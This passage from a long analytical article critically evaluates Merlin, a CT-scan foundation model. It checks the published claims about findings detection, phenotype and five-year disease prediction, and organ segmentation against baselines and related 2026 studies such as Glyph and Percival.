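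The release's claim that Merlin "exceeded or matched the specialist models across all tasks" is more cautious than the paper's discussion section, where Blankemeier and colleagues write, "We outperform carefully chosen single-task baseline models across all tasks." Their results contradict this. When trained on all the scans, nnU-Net scored slightly higher than Merlin at outlining organs. In predicting diabetes within five years, the network first trained on photographs had an AUROC of 0.74 and Merlin 0.72, although the confidence intervals overlap.

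"Exceeded or matched" is defensible if such small deficits count as ties. "Specialist" is misleading for most of the rivals. "All tasks" is too strong because the paper doesn't show that Merlin wins or ties on each of the 692 phenotypes. It compares the models by their averages across all the phenotypes and across the most and least common quarters. Yee's article for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*, more precisely describes the rivals in the findings test as existing 2D models.

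NIH's later summary for the public leaves out the claim about all tasks and says Merlin "struggled" to outline organs. That word is too harsh, since Merlin's Dice score came within about 0.006 of nnU-Net's.

The release also overstates Merlin's lead in predicting disease. NIH reports that Merlin could identify patients at higher risk of future disease 75% of the time, "versus 68% for the other model". Merlin scored 75% after fine-tuning on all the available labels, but 68% matches the other model's result with only a tenth of them. With all the labels, the other model scored 71%, so the gap is about 5 points instead of 7.

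NIH also undercounts the diagnosis codes in the training data, giving "nearly one million" when the training set has 1.84 million. NIH may have used 954,013, the number of codes in the whole dataset that come from ICD-9, the older of the two editions.

NIH also writes that the team tested Merlin on more than 50,000 abdominal scans from four hospitals. The paper reports 49,235 test scans, 5,137 from Stanford and 44,098 from three other sites. Of these, 6,243 are chest scans, which leaves 42,992 abdominal ones. The two public datasets add more scans, but not from these four hospitals. The team used the scans from other hospitals to test findings, matching and chest conditions. The paper reports no results from outside Stanford for phenotypes, future disease and report writing, which make up 699 of the 752 tasks.

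## How well does Merlin detect findings from a text description alone?

On Stanford's test scans, Merlin detects 30 findings from text descriptions with an average F1 of 0.741. Blankemeier and colleagues compared it with eight versions of three 2D models, and all eight scored lower than a program that answers yes for every scan. Merlin clearly learned something in training that the 2D models did not, but how much is harder to judge because F1 on a balanced test set depends heavily on how readily a model answers yes.

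### From a phrase to an answer

To look for ascites, the program compares the scan with presence phrases ("large volume ascites present") and absence phrases ("no ascites"), and picks the set with the higher average similarity. In an invented example with three phrases in each set, the scan's similarities are 0.31, 0.27 and 0.20 to the presence phrases and 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20 to the absence phrases. The averages are 0.26 and 0.22, so the answer is yes. Averages of 0.221 and 0.220 would also give a yes, because the size of the gap doesn't affect the answer.

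Averaging gives every phrase the same weight, but the presence phrases describe different sub-types, locations and severities, and no patient has all of them. A scan with a trace of fluid may match "large volume ascites present" poorly, which lowers its average. This could matter more for metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), because it can appear in the liver, bones, lungs and elsewhere.

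The prompt's wording can also change the result. In *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification*, Dahal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) point out that the chest CT model COLIPRI does worse with brief diagnostic prompts than with prompts phrased like a report. Merlin's prompts probably avoid this problem at Stanford, since the team used the same phrases to search Stanford's reports.

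### The 30 findings and their test scans

The 30 findings, which three radiologists helped choose, vary in size and in how hard they are for people to diagnose. They include an enlarged spleen, appendicitis, enlarged lymph nodes and a surgically absent gallbladder, which isn't a disease.

The team balanced positive and negative scans for each finding, so guessing scores the same on a rare finding as on a common one. But balancing can leave very few scans. The team's released labels mark each finding as positive, explicitly negative or unmentioned, and *NV-Reason-CT* explains that the zero-shot test leaves out the unmentioned ones. In *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models*, Kenia, McNamara and Lotter (2026) used the released test set of 5,125 scans. For aortic aneurysm, a dangerous widening of the body's main artery, they had 17 positive scans and 79 negative ones. The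 other 98% had no usable label. A balanced test drawn from these labels would contain 34 scans, and one more missed aneurysm would lower recall by about 6 points. The average over 30 findings is much steadier, but a score for a single rare finding is only a rough estimate.

Scans whose reports explicitly say a finding is absent may also differ from ordinary healthy scans. A radiologist who writes that there is no aneurysm may have had a reason to look for one, such as a slightly widened aorta. Such negatives would make the test harder. Leaving out scans with vague or unusual reports probably makes it easier, and the net effect is unknown.

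### The scores, and what guessing would score

On a balanced set, F1 depends on two rates. Let r be recall and f the share of negative scans that the model flags by mistake. Then

F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + f).

Always answering yes (r = f = 1) scores 0.667, and flipping a coin (r = f = 0.5) scores 0.5. A program that ignores the scan and answers yes at random in a share q of cases scores 2q ÷ (1 + 2q). The last column of the table uses this formula to show how often such a program would have to answer yes to match each model's score. The column is calculated from the published scores and does not measure the models' behaviour.

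| Model | Average F1 (95% interval) | Random guesser with the same F1 answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, off the shelf | 0.276 (0.262–0.288) | 19% of the time |
| BiomedCLIP, off the shelf | 0.285 (0.274–0.295) | 20% |
| OpenCLIP, fine-tuned on single slices | 0.272 (0.260–0.283) | 19% |
| ResnetCLIP, trained on single slices | 0.293 (0.279–0.305) | 21% |
| BiomedCLIP, fine-tuned on single slices | 0.432 (0.419–0.443) | 38% |
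| BiomedCLIP, lifted to 3D | 0.587 (0.568–0.604) | 71% |
| ResnetCLIP, lifted to 3D | 0.614 (0.595–0.623) | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, lifted to 3D | 0.632 (0.613–0.647) | 86% |
| Merlin | 0.741 (0.727–0.755) | No guesser can reach it |

The weakest rivals must have answered no to most questions. If a model does no worse than chance on each finding, it can have an average F1 of 0.276 only if it answers yes to at most 41% of the questions. It would reach that limit by always answering yes for 41% of the findings and no for the rest.

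A model that usually answers no may still be able to tell scans with a finding from scans without it. For example, a model might rate every scan as more similar to "no ascites" than to "large volume ascites present", by 0.02 when the patient has ascites and by 0.05 when the patient doesn't. It would rank every patient with ascites above every patient without it, so its AUROC would be a perfect 1. But it would always answer no, so its F1 would be 0. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.03 would make every answer correct.

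Some of the gap between Merlin and the other models could therefore come from a poorly placed threshold. Extending OpenCLIP to 3D raised its F1 from 0.272 to 0.632, but a random guesser could get the same increase by answering yes more often. Measuring AUROC would distinguish better detection from a better-placed threshold. *NV-Reason-CT* notes that Merlin's developers report only yes-or-no decisions for this task and no AUROC.

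Merlin's lead over the off-the-shelf models is the least informative, because their developers did not design them for whole CT scans. Judging each scan by its best-matching slice instead of the average would raise their scores only to about 0.36 and 0.38. Fine-tuning on single slices helped BiomedCLIP considerably but did not help OpenCLIP. The lifted models are Merlin's most serious competitors. Blankemeier and colleagues attribute Merlin's lead over them to the fact that it processes the full volume at once, but the lifted models also made only a tenth as many passes through the data during training.

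### What an F1 of 0.741 could mean in practice

Several quite different detectors would score 0.741 on a balanced set:

| Positive scans flagged | Negative scans flagged by mistake | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 0.741 |
| 74% | 26% | 0.741 |
| 90% | 53% | 0.741 |

A hospital might use the first to move urgent scans up the queue, because its alarms would rarely be wrong. The third would flag more than half of healthy patients.

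False alarms are a bigger problem when a finding is rarer. If 50 of 1,000 scans show it, the middle detector catches 37 of those and raises about 247 false alarms among the other 950. Only 13% of its alarms are right, and its F1 falls to 0.22, although the detector hasn't changed.

Two groups have tested Merlin without balancing the scans. Dahal and colleagues, mostly based at Duke University, ran the released model on the Stanford test set with re-created prompts and left out only the unmentioned findings. Merlin's average F1 was 0.47 and its AUROC was 0.72. The lower F1 is roughly what one would expect when positives are less common. AUROC doesn't depend on the balance, and 0.72 is modest. Differences in prompt wording may explain some of the shortfall.

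Kenia and colleagues used the size of the gap between the two similarities as a score, so they could also calculate AUROC. Merlin's AUROC for aortic aneurysm was 0.750. With 17 positive scans, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.89, so the true figure could be mediocre or very good.

### Easy and hard findings

Merlin does best on findings that are large or conspicuous. Blankemeier and colleagues found this pattern in scans from a hospital in another state, where the average F1 was lower, at 0.647. Performance there remained high for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), ascites, an enlarged spleen or prostate, a missing gallbladder, aortic aneurysm and anasarca (swelling throughout the body). It dropped for appendicitis, metastatic disease, enlarged lymph nodes and free air (gas that has escaped into the abdominal cavity).

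The team's explanation is that the second group depends on subtle, fine-grained features. This fits earlier work on other CT models, which Dahal and colleagues summarise as showing that models detect diffuse disease more reliably than small, focal lesions. In the lungs, for example, effusion and emphysema are easier to detect than nodules.

Merlin's design probably adds to the difficulty. It reduces the whole scan to one embedding, which has to represent an inflamed appendix or a few bubbles of gas along with the liver, the spine and everything else. Kenia and colleagues argue that whole-scan embeddings dilute fine anatomical detail. They kept Merlin's image encoder fixed and averaged its features separately over up to 44 anatomical structures outlined by TotalSegmentator. They then trained a small added network to relate the structures to one another and match them to the reports. This improved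 zero-shot detection overall, which suggests that Merlin's image features contain information that its single embedding loses or underuses.

The findings that are hard to detect include some of the most urgent. Free air can mean a perforated bowel, and appendicitis often needs surgery within a day or so. An average over 30 findings gives these the same weight as non-urgent findings, such as a previously removed gallbladder.

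The result for vertebral fracture, the 31st finding, is too uncertain to be a clear counterexample. Fractures can be subtle, and Merlin's F1 on the public VerSe spine scans was 0.767, above its average for the other 30 findings. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 (the paper gives both 0.623 and 0.630) to 0.87, roughly eight times as wide as the interval for the Stanford average. If the fracture test was balanced like the others, a program that always answers yes would score 0.667, which is within that interval. The team also cropped the scans around the fractures, which a hospital couldn't do for a fracture nobody had found yet.

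### Does zero-shot Merlin really beat a trained classifier?

Surprisingly, Merlin detected the 30 findings better from text prompts alone than with supervised training. Its zero-shot F1 averaged 0.741. For comparison, Blankemeier and colleagues trained linear probes on Merlin's frozen embeddings, using labels taken from the training reports. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.641 (0.574–0.701) with all the labels and 0.577 (0.516–0.634) with a tenth of them.

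The team says that zero-shot use draws on the alignment between images and language that Merlin learned in training, and that the same pattern appeared in the original experiments with CLIP, the general image-and-text method that Merlin builds on. This explanation is plausible for rare findings. If aneurysms are as rare in the training set as in the released test set, the probe had only about 50 positive examples to fit 2,049 parameters. The text encoder, by contrast, learned from every sentence about the aorta in 15,331 reports.

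But alignment can't fully explain the difference, because the zero-shot method is itself a linear classifier. Comparing the two average similarities is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the scan's embedding, with weights set by the phrases, and checking whether it is above zero. A probe on the same embedding could learn the same weights or better ones. The probe here used Merlin's embedding of 2,048 numbers instead of the 512 that it compares with text, but the argument still holds if a single linear step turns one into the other, as is common in such models. A probe that does much worse was therefore trained badly, overfitted to too few examples or evaluated on a different test.

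The probes may have been poorly trained. The team trained them from random starting weights for only 10 passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00001. With the optimiser they used, one step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. If the batches held 18 scans, as in Merlin's main training, 10 passes would take about 8,500 steps, and a weight could move by at most about 0.09 even if every step pushed it the same way. Most weights would move far less, and larger batches would have meant fewer steps and less movement. The random starting values were around 0.03, so the finished probes may still have contained a lot of noise.

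The two scores may also come from differently composed test sets. The paper describes balancing the scans for the zero-shot test, but for the probe experiment it mentions only sorting findings into positive, negative and missing. The probe's confidence interval is also much wider (0.127, against 0.028 for zero-shot Merlin), which would be odd if the team had scored both on the same scans with the same resampling method.

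A difference in balance could account for the entire gap. A detector that correctly classifies 74.1% of both positive and negative scans has an F1 of 0.741 when half the scans are positive and 0.641 when 31% are. If the probes were tested on an unbalanced set, it may be fairer to compare them with the 0.47 that Dahal and colleagues measured for zero-shot Merlin, which is lower than the probes' score.

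The threshold could have hurt the probes' performance even on a balanced test. A probe learns how common each finding is among its training labels. If 18% of the labelled scans show an aneurysm, as in the released test set, a well-calibrated probe gives an ambiguous scan a probability near 18%. The usual 50% cut-off then classifies that scan as negative, which lowers recall. The zero-shot method has no such built-in estimate.

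Text prompts are unlikely to have a general advantage, given results from outside Stanford. Dahal and colleagues trained supervised models on labels for the same 30 findings, and their best version reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.72 for zero-shot Merlin. They used other image encoders and trained the whole network, so their results don't show how well a well-trained probe on Merlin's own embeddings would do. To settle this, one could train such a probe until its validation score stops improving, then compare its AUROC with zero-shot Merlin's on the same scans, which would take little effort.

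## How well does Merlin predict present diagnoses and future disease?

Merlin ranks scans fairly well by the diagnoses that patients received during the same hospital visit, with an average AUROC of 0.812 over 692 phenotypes. But Blankemeier and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on diagnosis codes alone, and it scored within about 0.01 of that. For six chronic diseases recorded within five years of the scan, a fine-tuned Merlin averaged 0.757. That beat the other networks on average, but the comparison didn't include a simple formula based on the patient's age, which is probably the most important baseline.

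### From 16,553 codes to 692 phenotypes

One illness can have several ICD codes. For example, stage 4 chronic kidney disease is 585.4 in the ninth edition and N18.4 in the tenth. The phecode mapping merges such duplicates and near-duplicates, and each of Merlin's 1,692 phenotypes covers about ten codes.

A specific phenotype also counts towards the broader ones above it. Correctly ranking one scan of a patient with stage 4 kidney disease can therefore improve the score on three of the 692 tasks: stage 4 disease, chronic kidney failure and kidney failure in general.

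The team excluded exactly 1,000 phenotypes from the averages because too few test scans were positive for them. Merlin still gives users a probability for each of these phenotypes on every scan. The remaining 692 phenotypes each appear in about 160 of the 5,137 test scans on average.

Diagnosis codes are an imperfect record of patients' diseases. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a later Stanford study that searches Merlin's embeddings for signs of future disease, mentions missing codes, wrong codes, late entries and differences in coding habits between hospitals. A code can also describe something the doctor knew before ordering the scan. In that case, a correct prediction shows that the scan contains the information, but the doctor may learn nothing new from it.

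### The closest rival is Merlin without the reports

The table compares networks that the Merlin team trained on the same codes. The last column shows how many phenotypes each network predicted with an AUROC above 0.9.

| Network | Trained on | AUROC | AUPRC | Phenotypes above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | Codes | 0.736 | 0.088 | 8 |
| ConvNeXt, best version | Codes | 0.789 | 0.131 | 46 |
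| ResNet50 | Codes | 0.798 | 0.137 | 72 |
| ResNet152 | Codes | 0.801 | 0.140 | 79 |
| Merlin (ResNet152) | Codes and split reports | 0.812 | 0.142 | 93 |
| Merlin without report splitting | Codes and full reports | 0.814 | 0.153 | 103 |

The ResNet152 trained on codes alone is the closest thing here to a specialised tool, since it does only this job. Merlin leads it by 1.1 points of AUROC and 0.2 points of AUPRC. The AUROC lead probably isn't just due to chance in the choice of test scans, because Merlin's 95% interval is only 0.808 to 0.816, although retraining either network might shift its score by a fraction of a point. The AUPRC lead is negligible, and on the rarest quarter of the phenotypes the ResNet152 scores slightly higher than Merlin, at 0.054 against 0.050.

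So training on reports adds little to predicting diagnosis codes, though it matters a lot for detecting findings from text. This is expected, because both networks learned from the same 15,331 sets of codes and were tested on the same codes with new scans. The result is still respectable for Merlin, since also learning from reports could easily have made it worse at predicting codes.

Merlin isn't the best version of the model for this task either, since it scores higher on both measures without report splitting. The team accepted a small loss on 692 phenotypes for a large gain on 30 findings. That makes sense for a model meant to work with text, but it's an odd choice if one takes the count of 752 tasks seriously.

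Merlin's lead over ConvNeXt depends partly on how ConvNeXt was configured. Blankemeier and colleagues write that performance improves consistently with model size, but the small ConvNeXt (0.761) did worse than the tiny one (0.768). Kernel depth, the number of neighbouring slices each kernel covers, seems to have mattered more. When the team cut it from seven slices to three, the base-sized ConvNeXt's score rose from 0.773 to 0.789. More tuning might have narrowed the gap further. Merlin also predicted phenotypes better than the general-purpose imaging models from Microsoft and Google, neither of which had trained on the phenotype codes.

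### The phenotypes above 0.9

Merlin scored above 0.9 on 102 phenotypes according to the paper's main text, or 93 according to a table in the supplement. NIH wrote that Merlin's performance "rose to 90%" for a subset of 102 codes, but that subset is just the phenotypes with scores above 0.9, so the figure doesn't show an improvement. Any model with uneven scores has such a group, and even the Swin Transformer, the weakest network in the table, has eight phenotypes above 0.9.

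Choosing a group of phenotypes by their test scores also inflates the group's scores. Suppose Merlin's true AUROC for some phenotype is 0.85 and the test set has 21 positive scans. By the usual approximation, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so roughly one such phenotype in six would score above 0.9 by chance. The group's scores would probably be slightly lower on new scans. The team could have avoided this by choosing the phenotypes on the validation scans and reporting their scores on the test scans.

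Merlin does well on diseases of the liver, kidneys, ureters and digestive tract, all of which an abdominal scan shows directly. It scores above 0.85 on about 37% of the phenotypes.

Rarity hardly affects the AUROC, which is 0.804 for the most common quarter of phenotypes and 0.808 for the rarest. But the AUPRC drops from 0.290 to 0.050.

### What 0.812 means for false alarms

The table shows how a detector with an AUROC of 0.812 would perform at three thresholds on 1,000 scans, 30 of which have a certain diagnosis (3%, close to the average of 3.1%). Many different detectors have this AUROC. The table is based on a simple one, in which the scores of the positive and negative scans follow two bell curves of equal width.

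| Threshold | Cases caught (of 30) | False alarms (of 970) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 37 | 20% |
| Middle | 21 | 226 | 8.5% |
| Lenient | 27 | 496 | 5% |

The middle detector has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 70% and a specificity of about 77%, meaning that it correctly clears 77% of the scans without the diagnosis. Because negatives outnumber positives by 32 to 1, only about one in twelve of its alarms is right. Its AUPRC is about 0.17, compared with 0.142 for Merlin, so if anything the example overstates Merlin's performance.

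Running every phenotype at once makes the problem worse. An average scan is positive for about 21 of the 692 phenotypes and negative for the other 671. If Merlin performed on each phenotype as it does in the middle row, it would produce about 15 true positives and 156 false positives per scan. Many would overlap because the phenotypes overlap, but the list would still be too long for a radiologist to use.

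Blankemeier and colleagues suggest that Merlin could choose the right billing codes, which would reduce errors and rejected claims. That may work for a few common, well-predicted phenotypes with a strict threshold, but the averages are no reason to expect it to work for all 692.

Some of the "false" alarms would be real disease that nobody had coded, and these could be the most valuable alarms. Doctors would have to review the records of the patients Merlin flagged to find out how many there are.

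### Shrinking a spleen to test the model

A model can predict a diagnosis correctly without detecting the disease itself. For example, it could learn to predict sepsis from drains and catheters, which seriously ill patients often have and which are easy to see on a scan. Holland and colleagues broke embeddings of scans, reports and laboratory results into separate features and found that some represented tubes, drains and traces of surgery. They warn that these features could distort predictions based on the whole embedding.

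The Merlin team looked for such shortcuts with counterfactual images, using a method called Latent Shift. It relies on a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses a scan into a short list of numbers z and then rebuilds an image D(z) from the list. A program gives the rebuilt image to Merlin, which returns a prediction f, such as the probability of an enlarged spleen. The program then works out how f would respond to a small change in each number in z, and moves all of them in the direction that lowers it:

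z′ = z − λ × ∂f(D(z)) ÷ ∂z

Here λ sets the size of the step. The new image, D(z′), shows roughly what the same patient's scan would look like if Merlin's prediction for the disease were lower. The autoencoder is necessary because changing the voxels directly could lower the prediction by adding faint noise that means nothing to a human viewer. The autoencoder keeps the altered image close to a plausible scan.

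The team shows two cases. In the altered images, the fluid around one patient's left lung shrinks, and another patient's enlarged spleen gets smaller. In both cases, Merlin's prediction depends at least partly on the feature a radiologist would look at.

That's reassuring about two phenotypes. The team chose them because their signs are well understood and visible on a single slice, which also makes them two of the phenotypes where a shortcut is least likely. Phenotypes such as high blood pressure are harder to test because nobody knows quite what the altered image should show. A stronger test would use hundreds of scans, measure how much the spleen's volume changes and check whether anything else on the scan changes with it.

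### Who counts as a future patient

For the five-year task, the team fine-tuned Merlin to predict six diseases: chronic kidney disease, diabetes, high blood pressure, ischaemic heart disease (narrowed arteries to the heart), atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease and osteoporosis. It chose them because they are common and because early treatment can help. For each disease, every scan falls into one of four classes:

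| Class | Diagnosis codes for the disease | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0, healthy | None before the scan or in the next five years, with records for all five | Negative example |
| 1, progressor | First code within five years after the scan | Positive example |
| 2, already progressed | First code before the scan | None |
| 3, censored | None so far, but the records end within five years | None |

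"Healthy" here refers to one disease at a time, so a patient with diabetes can be a healthy example for osteoporosis. This was not a screening programme, though NIH's description of the task as predicting chronic disease in "healthy patients" could easily be read that way. All of these people had a reason for an abdominal CT, and most patients in the wider dataset were inpatients or emergency cases.

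The rules also require negative examples, but not positive ones, to have stayed alive and kept using the same hospital for the full five years. A patient who gets a diagnosis after three months and then moves away counts as positive, while one who moves away after three months without a diagnosis is excluded. Patients who die within the five years without the diagnosis are also excluded, which must remove many of the sickest people.

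One effect is to inflate the share of positives. Of the 515 training examples for high blood pressure, 111 (22%) are progressors, but that percentage is a poor guide to an ordinary patient's risk. Survival analysis avoids some of this inflation by counting each patient for as long as their records last.

The team took all the scans for this task from outside Merlin's main training and validation sets, and used 60% for fine-tuning, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The fine-tuned model has one output per disease and is trained on all six together. For each patient, training skips any disease for which the patient belongs to class 2 or 3.

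### The scores for six diseases

All three networks in the table are ResNet152s that the team fine-tuned on the same labels, but their earlier training differed. The first had trained only on everyday photographs from ImageNet, the second had also trained on diagnosis codes, and Merlin had trained on diagnosis codes and reports.

| Disease | Positive / negative training examples | Photographs only | Codes | Merlin |
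|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 90 / 513 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 80 / 474 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| High blood pressure | 111 / 404 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 69 / 518 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 136 / 504 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Osteoporosis | 68 / 527 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Average AUROC | | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The paper gives Merlin's average lead over the photograph network as a relative 7%. NIH may have subtracted 7 from 75 to get its incorrect figure of 68% for that network.

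Osteoporosis accounts for about 70% of Merlin's lead over the network trained on codes. On the other five diseases, the average difference is one point. A plausible reason is that radiologists often mention thin bones or an old compression fracture in passing, and these findings may never be coded, so a model trained on reports can learn about bone from many more patients. A version of Merlin trained on reports alone averaged 0.758, as good as the version trained on both reports and codes, so adding codes to the reports does not seem to improve forecasting.

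But osteoporosis also has the fewest positive examples, so luck could explain part of its score. If the test set has the same mix of patients as the training set and is a third of its size, only about 23 people in it were later diagnosed. The usual approximation then gives a margin of about ±0.11 around an AUROC of 0.80, whereas the paper's interval is 0.76 to 0.84, or ±0.04. Unless the test set was much larger than the split implies, the published intervals are too narrow, and most of the differences within a row of the table could easily be due to chance.

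Pretraining seems to make no difference for diabetes, where Merlin trails slightly. A ResNet152 and a Swin Transformer, both trained from random weights with just 80 positive examples, scored 0.74 and 0.73. These two networks were mostly far behind on the other five diseases. Whatever predicts diabetes on these scans must be easy to learn. Body fat is an obvious candidate, and if that is the signal, weighing and measuring patients might predict diabetes nearly as well.

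The team also repeated the fine-tuning with about a tenth of the labels, which left between 9 and 20 positive examples per disease. Merlin averaged 0.708, almost the same as the photograph network with all the labels. This is an advantage for a hospital that has few labelled cases, but results from so few examples are erratic. The network trained on codes fell to 0.62 on average. For high blood pressure, it learned from 11 positive patients and scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, though a different 11 might have produced a very different score.

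### Does the scan add anything to age?

CT scans show signs of age, such as calcified arteries, thinner bones and muscle replaced by fat. The patients in Merlin's dataset had an average age of 54 with a standard deviation of almost 20 years, so two patients picked at random will often be decades apart in age. A program given only their ages would usually identify which of the two was more likely to develop osteoporosis or heart disease. The Merlin team compared its model with other image networks, but not with a program based on age alone.

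Work on other data suggests that the simple program would compete closely with Merlin. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) compared a model called HealthFormer with a baseline of age, sex and body mass index (BMI) on 30 outcomes in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used the concordance index, which resembles AUROC but also takes into account when people fall ill. For chronic kidney disease, HealthFormer scored 0.834, about 0.09 above the baseline, so age, sex and BMI alone must have scored around 0.74. Merlin's AUROC for kidney disease is 0.77.

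The two figures aren't directly comparable because the people, the measure and the definition of the disease all differ. UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so age could well predict more in a hospital population with a much wider range of ages.

Better-designed studies include such baselines. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026), which uses hospital records without CT, compares four models on 131 disease groups over five years. The first uses only age and sex. The second adds a standard score for the patient's existing illnesses, the third instead adds an embedding of the patient's history, and the fourth uses everything. If the fourth beats the second, the embedding contains information that the hospital didn't already have in a simpler form.

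The same design would suit Merlin. The baseline should include whatever a doctor can easily get, such as smoking, blood pressure, routine blood tests and the established risk scores for heart disease. Merlin would have to improve on that baseline's AUROC, and its predicted risks would have to match observed rates, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. Researchers would also have to show that a warning changes what happens to the patient. High blood pressure and diabetes already have cheap, reliable tests, so a warning from a CT scan helps only if it reaches people who would otherwise go untested. Osteoporosis looks more promising, because it often goes unnoticed until a bone breaks.

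### What remains after adjustment

Glyph comes closest to this kind of test for Merlin itself. Its team, which shares several members with Merlin's, used embeddings of scans from Merlin and embeddings of reports and blood tests from two other models. For each type of data, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a set of features, only a few of which are active in any one patient. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as ascites or a calcified aorta. Merlin's embeddings yielded 343 of the 4,285 features.

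Holland and colleagues then tested every feature against 141 diseases that first appeared in the records between one and four years after the scan. The one-year gap improves on the Merlin study, which counts diagnoses from the day of the scan, because it excludes many patients who already had undetected disease. Of 604,185 pairs of feature and disease, 4,463 passed a strict test for statistical significance, and about half of those involved features from the scans. The main cohort has 20,391 scans, exactly as many as Merlin's training and validation sets combined, so Merlin had trained on most of them. But 74% of the associations also held at a second hospital.

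The group then adjusted each association for age, sex, race, BMI, alcohol and smoking, and for ten other features closely tied to it. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained. Ascites, for example, was linked to 68 later diseases before the adjustment and 14 after it, and an enlarged spleen to 48 before and 30 after. The drop shows how much of the predictive power in such embeddings reflects general ill health. Age and habits don't necessarily explain the 73% of associations that disappeared, because the ten extra features make the test much stricter than an ordinary adjustment.

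Merlin's 0.77 for chronic kidney disease may depend mainly on information about the blood vessels. In the kidney results, no feature of the kidneys themselves, from scans or reports, tracked the disease's progress well. Calcification of the aorta did better. It was linked to 10 of 13 kidney outcomes, and 4 of those links remained after adjustment.

The dementia results are the best evidence that scans may carry information about the arteries that radiologists' written reports leave out. The group combined five features of hardened arteries from the scans. Adjusting for a radiologist's list of risk factors, including age, smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure and statin use, lowered the odds ratio for later dementia from 2.28 to 1.41, still clearly above 1, the value for no association. For similar features from the reports, the odds ratio fell from 1.61 to 0.93.

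An association that remains after adjustment may still not improve prediction. Holland and colleagues built models from risk markers in the medical literature, then added the ten best Glyph features for each disease. Across 21 outcomes, the average AUROC on held-out patients rose from 0.749 to 0.774. For dementia, it barely changed, from 0.871 to 0.870. The largest gains were in metabolic, blood and infectious diseases. Because the added features include blood tests and reports, Merlin accounts for only part of the improvement.

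Merlin's five-year scores don't support the suggestion in NIH's public summary that it can detect features trained radiologists cannot see, because no radiologists were asked to make the same forecasts. Glyph offers a little more support, since nearly half of its high-risk imaging features don't appear consistently in the radiology reports. One of them, a pattern around the liver and bile ducts, is linked to 96 of the 141 diseases, and the researchers couldn't fully explain it. But radiologists may leave visible features out of their reports. Another of these features, which predicts sepsis, turned out on inspection to be badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

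### Percival, a larger test of the same idea

In October 2026, a team at the University of Pennsylvania published Percival, which applies much the same idea as Merlin to far more data. According to Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026), the team used roughly 400,000 scans from about 50,000 patients in the Penn Medicine BioBank. That is 26 times as many scans as in Merlin's training set but less than five times as many patients, because each Percival patient has about eight scans on average.

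The preprint *Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk* describes a model that learns by matching scans to reports, much as Merlin does, but without diagnosis codes. In more than 20,000 people held out of training, the model's embeddings correlated with body size, several blood tests and a wide range of diagnoses, including some that doctors don't normally look for on CT. The team also studied later illness using survival analysis, which allowed it to include patients with short records.

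This makes it more likely that Merlin's results on diagnoses reflect something general about CT scans and reports rather than a quirk of Stanford's records. It doesn't settle whether Merlin adds useful information, because a hospital can measure body size and run blood tests without a scan. An embedding that correlates with those measurements could predict disease without giving a doctor any new information.

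Penn Medicine's release highlights that Percival flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia "much more reliably" than TotalSegmentator, which it calls a similar model. The comparison is weak because TotalSegmentator wasn't designed to find pneumonia, though its outlines are a reasonable source of measurements for a disease classifier. A dedicated pancreatic cancer detector would be a much harder test. Percival is still in preclinical testing, and its developers hope to start trying it out for regular clinical use in early 2027.

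## How well does Merlin outline organs compared with a dedicated tool?

With 293 labelled training scans, the dedicated tool nnU-Net outlined 20 organs and bones slightly better than Merlin, by about 0.006 in Dice score. With only about 29 scans, Merlin was ahead by 4.7% on average. Merlin's training on reports and codes seems to reduce the number of labelled scans a developer needs, but a dedicated tool does at least as well when there are plenty of them.

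### How nnU-Net fits itself to a dataset

Segmentation means labelling every voxel of a scan with the structure it belongs to, such as liver, spleen or background. Counting the voxels labelled "liver" gives the liver's volume. Doctors planning radiotherapy also need outlines to aim at a tumour and spare the organs around it. Outlining one CT scan by hand can take from half an hour to several hours, according to *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*.

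nnU-Net builds on an earlier design, the U-Net, which has two halves. The encoder shrinks the image step by step while working out what each region contains. The decoder enlarges the result to the original size and labels each voxel. Shrinking loses detail, so "skip connections" copy the encoder's intermediate results across to the decoder at matching sizes. The deep layers supply the information that a region is kidney, and the early layers show where its edge runs.

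nnU-Net adds a program that designs a U-Net for each new dataset. The program measures the scans' dimensions and voxel spacing, including how much longer the voxels are in one direction than in the others. It uses these measurements to set a standard voxel size, the size of the blocks the network processes at a time, the kernel size, and the number of layers. It then trains the network from random weights.

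An experiment in *nnFoundation*, by Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), shows how much this matters. The group, which includes several of nnU-Net's developers, trained networks on a public pancreas dataset whose voxels are much longer in one direction than in the other two. The table gives Dice scores multiplied by 100. The pretrained weights come from the group's own model, not Merlin.

| | Random starting weights | Pretrained weights |
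|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Design adapted to the dataset | 63.7 | 67.0 |

Adapting the design raised the score by 7.2 points, pretraining raised it by 5.3, and doing both raised it by 10.5. Merlin is pretrained but has a fixed design, while nnU-Net adapts its design but is not pretrained.

### Giving Merlin a decoder

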